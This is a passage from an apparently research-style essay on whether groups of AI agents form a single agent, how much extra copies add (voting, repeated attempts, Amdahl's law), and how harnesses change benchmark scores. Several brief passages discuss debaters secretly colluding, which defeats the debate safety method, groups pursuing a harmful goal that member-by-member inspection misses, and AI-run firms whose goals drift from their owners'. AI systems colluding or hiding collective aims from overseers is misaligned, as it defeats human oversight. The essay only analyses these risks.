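Some AI collectives can also avoid the problem in a way that human committees rarely can. The theorem is about rules that derive the group's view from its members' views, and a proof checker's output doesn't depend on those views. A collective that adds a lemma to its shared notes only when the checker accepts a proof gets consistent mathematical beliefs without a vote. It still needs a way to decide which lemmas to try, and most fields have no such checker.

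### Corporations as artificial intelligence

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) finds that organised groups and AI systems can meet the same three conditions for agency. In List's view, a corporation is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, whereas robots run on electronic hardware and animals on biological hardware. A collective of AI agents combines two of these types, because its members run on electronic hardware but form a group through messages, votes and job descriptions, much as people do.

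The comparison doesn't make every group an agent. List excludes pedestrians on a street, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate on a public good. The strikers share an intention and act together, but the individual workers remain the agents. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree. A company's managers can fight over its direction for years, and the company still qualifies if we can't explain what it does without treating it as having aims.

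List uses this last point to argue that group agents are real. Economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, with the same rational choice models they use for individuals. If the best explanation of some behaviour has to mention an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe the agent exists, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them.

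The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied agency more closely to prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it is one. A volcano is not an intentional system, because physics and geology predict it better. The team of 50,000 that played chess against Kasparov probably is, at least for chess, since the obvious way to predict its moves was to assume that it wanted to win.

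List counters that successful prediction is only evidence of agency. On List's stricter view, the chess team would also need states that function as its beliefs and goals. It isn't clear that the team had them, because voters could choose one move as part of an attack and the next as part of a defence, without the team having a plan of its own. This disagreement matters less for AI collectives, because developers who have the complete record of messages and shared notes can both test how well the intentional stance predicts the group and look for such states directly.

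### A causal test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) expresses the idea of predictive usefulness mathematically. It starts with a detailed causal model of the group, which represents each member's decisions, the events that follow, and what each member is trying to maximise. The model also represents the policy behind each decision, so one can ask how a member would change its policy if something else in the system changed.

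In this framework, a decision-maker is an agent if its policy is the best one for some fixed goal, whatever the rest of the system is like. Every policy is "best" for a goal that values all outcomes equally, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two situations. A thermostat with a fixed policy doesn't adapt when someone rewires it to a cooler. It keeps switching on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder.

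The next step is to build a simpler model in which one agent replaces the group. The simple model is valid if it gives the right answer after any relevant change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{y}(\tau(V)) = \mathbb{P}^{*}_{\omega(y)}(V^{*})$$

On the left, someone makes a change $y$ to the detailed model, lets the members respond, and translates the outcome $V$ into the simple model's terms with the mapping $\tau$. On the right, someone translates the change itself with $\omega$, applies it to the simple model, and lets the single agent respond. If both routes always lead to the same possible outcomes, we may treat the group as one agent. The simple model has to correctly predict what the group *would* do under such changes, as well as fit its past behaviour.

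Jørgensen and colleagues first consider a common design in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the real reward as its goal, and an earlier method for reading incentives from causal diagrams suggests that neither has a reason to influence the state of the world that produces that reward. But the pair behaves as if it had such a reason. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent that maximises the real reward is a valid model of the pair, so the combined system has a goal that neither part has.

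Agents that share a goal don't necessarily count as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The two-agent model therefore has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the one-agent model is not valid. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick 1, and the pair would count as one agent. Whether a group is an agent can thus depend on how its members reason about each other, even when their goals stay the same.

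Most real groups will fit a one-agent model only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate how to measure the fit with a simulation in which five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home and suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that predicted no change in pollution.

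| How each country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The first result is unsurprising because under that system the country maximises the sum of its citizens' benefits, and the goal in the five-agent model has the same mathematical form. The median vote is a better test because nothing guaranteed a good fit. List and Pettit's theorem is relevant to the random dictator, since having one decision-maker makes a group's views consistent on each occasion. But if the decision-maker is different each time, the country has no lasting goal from which to predict its behaviour. Part of the error may also arise just because it is hard to fit a model to random outcomes.

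Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if no member would change its policy in response to changes elsewhere in the system and the simple model keeps all the information that the members act on. The result might be useful in AI debate, a safety method in which two systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The method fails if the debaters secretly act as one. But the theorem is only a first step, because capable debaters adapt to each other. The framework is also limited to groups that have settled into stable behaviour and doesn't describe groups that are still learning.

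### One model in a harness

A model in a harness meets all of these tests fairly well. Its prompt contains a goal, its notes and tool results work like beliefs, and the loop lets it act. Users predict its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to finish the task, and when they change the task, its behaviour changes accordingly. It also has no members whose votes could conflict.

A group can still contradict itself over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The September decision has to fit the earlier ones or revise them. A long-running AI agent is in a similar position, because each call to the model starts with only the written record. If the harness has shortened that record and left out an earlier decision, a later call may contradict it.

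It is less clear whether the agent is the model or the model together with its harness. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a mind can include things outside the head. In its main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Because Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it without a second thought, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked. By this reasoning, the notes a harness stores are part of the agent's memory. The case is stronger than Otto's because a model without a harness keeps nothing from one call to the next.

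The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. A pencil doesn't become part of a mathematician's thinking just because she calculates with it. The objection seems right for some parts of a harness. A search engine that thousands of agents share is no more part of one agent than a public library is part of each reader. But the objection is less convincing for private notes that guide an agent's every step. The causal test is a practical way to decide, because it draws the boundary where it best predicts how the system will respond to changes.

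John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar problem about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Since the person understands none of it, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even though the person does not. By the same reasoning, a whole harness can have an ability that none of its parts has.

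Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head, so that the whole system was inside them, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply respond that one head could then contain two systems, one of which understands. The AI counterpart of memorising the rulebook is training a model to do what its harness used to do. That would move the ability into the model, but wouldn't settle whether anything understands. In both Dennett's account and List's, agency depends on how a system works or behaves, not on whether it understands in Searle's sense.

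### A centrally directed group of copies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models, and sends out a cluster of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they began as identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues count each stable and coherent set of goals as one agent. Counting models or instances would not work, because copies may share one goal, have competing goals, or share some goals and compete over others.

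An orchestrator can keep a group's beliefs consistent by deciding what the group accepts. If the other agents do what it asks and report honestly, an observer can predict the whole group's behavior from the orchestrator's goal. The group then acts as one agent, but perhaps in an uninteresting sense, since its beliefs and goals are just the orchestrator's. One could equally describe it as a single agent with many capable tools. The group may still be able to do far more than the orchestrator could alone.

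Without good direction, copies that share a goal can still fail to act as one agent. Carlini's 16 agents had the same goal, yet they overwrote each other's fixes to the same bug. A single agent controlling all 16 would have divided up the bugs. Like the two agents stuck at 0 and 0, each did something sensible from its own position, but the group did badly. Copies do have one advantage here, because a copy that knows the others run the same model may be able to predict their reasoning, which could make it easier to settle on the better outcome.

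*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) distinguishes groups that act as integrated units from loose collections of agents, and concludes that effective groups need both shared objectives and complementary contributions. Copies of the same model can get shared objectives from a common prompt, but their contributions are less likely to complement each other unless an orchestrator or a harness gives them different work.

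### An automated firm

A firm run by AI agents is probably the strongest candidate for a group agent that is distinct from its members. It can have accounts, contracts and policies that persist after the instances that set them up shut down. It can agree on its principles first and then derive particular decisions from them, which is List and Pettit's method of voting on premises. List notes that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human.

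Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for such firms, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property and make contracts, and every official action would need a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other AIs limited permissions. The proposal is mainly about accountability, but it includes an argument about how a group comes to have coherent goals:

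1. AI agents need resources, especially computing power, to achieve almost any goal.
2. An A-corp's resources are at the disposal of whoever controls it, so its managers will share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
3. Managers who choose badly will lose resources to agents with other aims, and their firms will eventually fail.
4. The firms that survive will be those that pursue coherent goals.

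The argument is plausible over the long run, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular firm is coherent today. Human firms face the same pressure, and some survive for decades with departments that work against each other. An incoherent firm can also do a lot of harm before it runs out of money. Even a coherent firm may not pursue its owner's goals. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals to match those of its top AI managers, or possibly those of a large, united group of lower-level agents whose work the managers need.

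### A market of agents

A market is a harder case because it can have something like beliefs without having goals. Suppose traders can buy and sell three contracts. One pays $1 if P is true, another pays $1 if Q is true, and the third pays $1 if both are true. If the first two cost 90 cents each and the third costs 50 cents, a trader can sell the first two, buy the third, and make at least 30 cents whatever happens. Such trades push the prices back towards consistency. A market can therefore avoid something like the discursive dilemma without a vote or a leader, although prices express degrees of confidence rather than the yes-or-no judgements in List and Pettit's theorem.

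But consistent prices don't give a market a goal of its own. Each trader has goals, and the result may serve none of them in particular. Economists sometimes model all the buyers in a market as one "representative" consumer, and under special assumptions this predicts total demand correctly. It usually fails when money moves from one group of buyers to another, because total demand changes in a way that no single consumer's would. Under the causal test, the market is at best an agent in a limited sense, because the one-agent model works for some changes and not for others.

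Like strikers, most markets would fail List's test, because what happens in them can be explained by what the individuals do. A market could pass if its agents began to coordinate, for instance by keeping prices high together. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the safety of Drexler's services model depends on preventing such unwanted collective agents.

### What it means to be superhuman without being a single agent

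The usual definitions of superintelligence don't require a single agent. The threshold set by Genewein and colleagues concerns only performance, so a group of systems could meet it without a common aim. For example, a market of specialised AI services might cure diseases and design better chips than any human organisation could, with no goals beyond those of its separate customers and services. Nobody could negotiate with the market as a whole or predict its behaviour from one overall purpose.

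A superhuman collective could also contain several agents with competing goals. Rival laboratories already advance a science together, and rival automated firms might do so faster than humans could. People also create competition deliberately when they set two AI systems to debate each other. Anyone predicting what such a collective will do would have to know each side's goals and how the sides respond to each other. Its behaviour could change abruptly if one side won or if they joined forces.

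The remaining possibility is that the collective has a goal that none of its members has, as the actor and critic do when they maximise the real reward together. Strictly speaking, this collective is a single agent, though none of its members is that agent. Inspecting the members one at a time is most misleading in this case, because each could have a harmless goal while the group pursues a harmful one.

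We can't tell from a successful result which of these descriptions is correct. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could have produced the same Navier–Stokes proof as one group agent, as an orchestrator with many helpers, or as thousands of separate agents that passed each other useful lemmas. To find out, someone would have to change conditions during a run, for example by making one line of attack require far more resources, and see whether the group redistributed its work as a single planner would.

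## Calculations of what many copies can add to one

One can estimate how much a collective gains from each extra member, whether or not the collective counts as an agent. Copies of one model can add to it in four basic ways: making repeated attempts, voting, checking each step of a long job, or dividing the work. Each way has a short formula for estimating the gain, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

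A fair test of the strong aggregate claim compares the group with a single instance that has unlimited time and a plain harness that lets it keep notes and start again. If that instance could eventually do whatever the group does, the group adds speed or reliability but no new ability.

### Repeated attempts with a perfect verifier

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

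$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The calculation also assumes a perfect verifier, and a good proof checker comes close to one. For 10,000 attempts the formula gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.995% |
| 0.000001 | about 1% |
| 0 | 0 |

A few attempts at each of the first two problems would probably all fail, so they wouldn't show which problem is easier. But 10,000 agents would almost certainly solve one and almost certainly fail at the other, which would take about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success.

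A lone instance that makes the same attempts one after another has the same odds of success. If each attempt takes an hour, it needs up to 14 months to do what 10,000 agents do in an hour. The gain in this formula is therefore speed. If $p$ is exactly zero, neither more agents nor more time will help.

An easy mistake is to put an average success rate into the formula. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt in 1,000 across a large set of problems. If every problem has a success rate of 0.001, 10,000 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. If the model instead always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the rest, the extra attempts achieve nothing.

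Even a small error rate in the verifier can also make most accepted answers wrong. If $p$ is 0.001 and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, 10,000 attempts will produce about 10 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones that pass. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are then correct, and more attempts don't raise that percentage.

The formula describes agents that work independently. Agents that share what they learn may do better, and *s³* (2026) reports that groups trained to cooperate beat independent agents with the same training and text budgets.

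### Majority votes

A group without a verifier can still vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if voters on a yes-or-no question are independent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For an odd number of voters $n$, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

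$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those $k$ voters are a majority. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time are right about 65% of the time by majority vote, and 101 such voters are right about 98% of the time. On average 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and the number is usually within about five of that, so it rarely falls to 50.

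By the same calculation, voting can make a group less accurate than each of its voters. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

Condorcet's result depends on independence. If the votes have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent votes. The group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

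$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 101 voters and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4.8. However many voters join, it never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 5 here. A majority vote of five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 68% of the time. The accuracy of the correlated group depends on exactly how its members share errors, but a standard model, the beta-binomial distribution, puts it at about 67%.

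Copies of one model are likely to share errors because they have the same trained network and often the same prompt. If the training texts repeated a false claim, every copy may have learned it. Randomness in how a model writes produces some variety, so a vote can remove arithmetic slips that only a few copies make, but it helps much less with a misconception they all have. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report from Epoch AI, Phil Trammell (2026) calls this lack of diversity a severe limitation today. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects the problem to ease because developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter brains.

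Even when the copies' errors are independent, voting only makes the answer more reliable. A single instance could do the same by answering the question 101 times, starting fresh each time, and counting its answers.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, a single failed step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

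Now let three agents do every step independently and continue with the majority's answer. A step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003$$

The chance of finishing the whole job rises to about 74%. With five agents it is 99%.

By comparison, if 10,000 agents each attempt the whole job alone and a perfect verifier inspects only the finished products, at least one agent succeeds about 35% of the time, after as many as ten million steps of work. Three agents who vote at each step succeed more often, with only 3,000 steps. For long jobs, the timing of checks can therefore matter far more than the number of agents.

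Shared errors again reduce the benefit. Suppose all the copies make the same mistake on one step in 1,000, and their other mistakes are independent. Each agent is still right on 99% of steps, but three copies voting on each step now finish the job only about 29% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 37%. A single instance that did every step three times would get the same results, so here too the gain is in reliability.

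There is some evidence about whether real agents fail in this way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate explained how success fell with task length on a set of research-engineering tasks, where length is the time a human would take. On this view, each agent has a half-life, so one that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 0.1% of ten-hour tasks.

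In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If $T$ is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

When $k=1$, the failure rate is constant. When $k$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which makes a big difference on long tasks:

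| Length of task | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $T$ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Ten times $T$ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lone agent therefore does much better on very long tasks than the simple chain predicts, and it has less need for other agents to check its work. But the figures are least certain at 99% reliability, where the chain calculation starts. Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and makes the tasks that agents complete 99% of the time 20 times as long.

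*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the falling failure rate may come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has an even chance of failing in each hour of the others. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall with time, although it never changes on any given task. If this is the explanation, the chain calculation still holds for the harder tasks, where a group would be most useful.

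### Work that has to happen in sequence

Dividing a job among agents saves time only on the parts that they can do at once. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose one agent needs one unit of time for a job, a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, and $n$ agents divide the rest perfectly. They finish in $s+(1-s)/n$, so the job goes faster by a factor of

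$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one. Ten thousand agents are 19.96 times as fast, and no number of agents can reach 20 times the speed of one.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If 5% of the work had to happen in sequence, one agent following the same route would have needed at most 73 days. If only 0.1% did, it would have needed at most about nine years. The true share is unknown, but the more sequential a problem is, the less remarkable a large group's speed is, because one agent would not have needed so much longer.

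Real projects don't divide neatly into a sequential part and a parallel part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a project as a network of steps, each of which can start only when certain earlier ones are finished. A typical network, modelled on searches for better ways to train AI systems, has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step in the first layer takes one unit of time and a step in the last takes ten. Finishing a step in the last layer requires completing a chain of 17 steps in order, which takes about 93 units on average. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to complete all the steps, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times as fast.

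Amdahl's formula compares how long one agent and many agents take to do the same job. It therefore applies only to jobs that one agent can do, and it can only show a gain in speed. It also keeps the size of the job fixed. In practice, people with more agents often attempt something bigger, such as testing more approaches to a problem, and the share of the work that must be done in sequence may then be smaller.

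### How many researchers a field can use at once

Trammell applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add nothing to each other's work. Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time and combine the results.

Trammell therefore assumes a limit on how much effort research can absorb at once, which the usual models leave out. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell's model adds a quantity called "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or agents divide, coordinate and combine their work. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. A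 simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time would raise the limit, as would better software for coordinating teams of agents.

This matters most if AI automates AI research, since better AI could then run more AI researchers, who could improve AI further. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of ever-faster progress holds. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

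Experiments are one constraint on what extra copies can add. More computing power allows more experiments at once, but a single training run still contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Naam cites an OpenAI figure that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This is consistent with the constraint but doesn't isolate the cause, because experiments also need computing power. Coordination may be a smaller obstacle for copies than for people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.

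*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a related result by separating the amount of automated labour from AI capability. In its model, extra labour brings research closer to a ceiling that only more capable AI can raise. Greater capability can't sustain exponential growth either if the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

Other economists are less worried about bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes progress in one field that helps research in others, and economic growth that pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Trammell doesn't deny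 that an explosion is likely, but argues that forecasts of its timing leave out a quantity that hardly anyone has measured.

### Ord's estimate for groups of agents

Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*, from September 2026, gives one such measurement. Genewein and colleagues cite the essay when they discuss how groups can finish sooner at a higher total cost. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time.

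Ord describes the pattern with an exponent, $\lambda$, that economists use for human researchers who "step on each other's toes". A group of $n$ agents performs as well as one agent that uses $n^\lambda$ times as many tokens as each of them. Ord finds that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as using three to five times as many tokens, which puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

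If the pattern held up to 10,000 agents, the group would match a single agent that used between 81 and 625 times as many tokens as each member. The group would therefore use between 16 and 123 times as many tokens in total as that single agent. On these figures, a group can get a result sooner than a single agent but uses many more tokens to do so. Ord had hoped that $\lambda$ would be lower, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

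Extending the pattern this far is risky, because very different formulas can give similar results for small groups. If four agents work twice as fast as one, that fits both Amdahl's formula with a third of the work sequential and Ord's with $\lambda=0.5$. The predictions are still close for ten agents, at 2.5 and 3.2 times the speed of one, but for 10,000 agents they are 3 and 100 times. Trammell suggests an experiment that could help decide between such formulas, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

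How the agents are arranged also affects the result. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites a finding that many small teams working separately beat one large team with the same total number of agents. A group may sometimes use less compute than a single agent. Epoch AI gives the example of a task with five independent parts. An agent that does them in sequence still has the first four in its context when it starts the fifth, and the model repeatedly processes that irrelevant text. Five agents avoid this, but so does one agent whose harness clears the context after each part.

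### Groups whose members differ

In all of these calculations, one copy could, given enough time, do anything that a group of identical copies can do. But a group whose members have different abilities can do things that no member could ever do alone. Suppose a job has two steps. One agent succeeds at the first step 90% of the time but can never do the second, and another succeeds at the second step 90% of the time but can never do the first. Together they finish the job 81% of the time, though neither could ever finish it alone.

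Patchwork AGI depends on such combinations. They are harder to find among copies of one model, because if one copy can never do a step, the others with the same tools and information can't either. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial and that their gains often come from working in parallel.

Even this example supports only a limited version of the aggregate claim. It shows that two particular agents need each other, but the arithmetic does not rule out training a third agent that can do both steps.

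A deadline can also turn a difference in speed into a difference in ability. If defenders must find a flaw in their software before attackers do, an agent that would take a year is too slow, but 10,000 copies of it might find the flaw in time. The calculations therefore don't rule out tasks that only a group can complete in time, although a faster or better model could later complete them alone.

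## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness

The calculations above assumed a plain harness. To find out what a better one adds, researchers run the same model, with the same weights, in two harnesses and compare the scores. Any difference beyond chance comes from the harness or from the extra computing it uses, and many published gains include both.

### Proofs at the Mathematical Olympiad

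The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems that each require a full proof. MathArena, which tests models on such contests, had models write 32 solutions to each of the 2025 problems and choose their own best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the same three models in a loop:

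1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. In a separate call, the same model acts as verifier and lists errors and gaps.
3. The model can remove false alarms from the list, then revises the solution and sends it back to the verifier.
4. The harness accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each model. It had no web search, code or other tools, so all the mathematics came from the model. MathArena later ran the loop on a university contest held after Huang and Yang released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human participants.

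Checking probably accounts for only part of this gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each further step gave it more tokens to reason with, whereas making 32 separate attempts doesn't lengthen any of them. Huang and Yang also repeated the loop as often as they needed to, without matching the baseline's budget, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of extra computation.

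In early runs, the researchers gave the model hints for two of the problems, such as to use induction. It later solved both without hints by using more computation, so the hints weren't necessary. All three models failed the sixth problem, apparently because they lacked an idea that repeated checking couldn't supply.

### Refinement harnesses on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a refinement harness, the model typically writes the rule as a program, the harness runs it on the example pairs, and the model uses any mismatches to try again.

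ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmarks, verified a harness of this kind by the company Poetiq. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% for $1.90 per task. A newer model could therefore nearly match the harness's score at a much lower cost, though this doesn't show that training had absorbed Poetiq's harness, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies.

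Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) tests one harness, written in 350 lines of code, on three models. The harness gives the model a workspace where it can run programs and keep their results. It also allows up to nine sub-agents, so the gain may not all come from the workspace.

| Model | Score without the harness | Score with it | Cost per task | Share of failures removed |
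|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | $1.37 → $10.40 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% (on 107 of 120 puzzles) | 70.3% | $2.05 → $5.03 | about 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | $3.81 → $6.94 | 30% |

The harness added 21 points to Opus 4.5's score and 6 to Opus 4.6's, but it removed the same share of failures for both. Opus 4.6 already solved 79% of the puzzles, so it could gain at most 21 points. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that better models benefit less from a harness.

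### Which part of a harness produces the gain

A gain could come from more attempts, a verifier, tools, memory, or knowledge that people built into the harness. Most studies change several of these at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is useful because it changes only memory.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. Agents earn credit for the levels they complete, but less if they need more actions than people do. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

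Neither change added a verifier, a tool or advice about the games, and the run used less compute, so the gain must come from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted the result as fair because the settings are general ones that any customer can use.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of a newer model show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, with one that retains reasoning and summarises long conversations. These are some of the scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

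| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning retained | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort. Without it, extra effort generally helped but never made up the difference. The gap of at least 36 points may be better described as a loss caused by the standard harness than as a gain from the second one, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at these games.

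### Harnesses that AI systems write

Coding agents can now do much of the harness engineering themselves. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and full records of earlier harnesses and writes a new one, while the model that does the tasks stays fixed. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that does the tasks also groups its failures into patterns and proposes small changes to its own harness.

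A search like this runs the tasks many times, so its gain might come from the extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic rewriting with simpler ways of using a similar budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rewriting the harness was no better than the simpler methods. On ARC-AGI-3, rewriting it for each game improved on an ordinary search by 80%, perhaps because a harness can store what the agent learns about a game's rules.

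In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether such improvements carry over to new games. They ran each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times. In every run, the model built its own ARC-AGI-3 harness, played five games, studied the records and revised the code twice. The experiment cost at least $18,129.

The revisions raised the average score on the five practice games by 8.4 points. On twenty other games, the average rose by only 2.8 points, from 24.5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so there may have been no real gain. Individual results varied widely. One GPT-5.6 Sol harness rose from 29.2 to 53.6 at about the same cost after changes to its memory, observations and limits on actions. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 when the revisions replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and limited notes, though its cost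 fell by three quarters.

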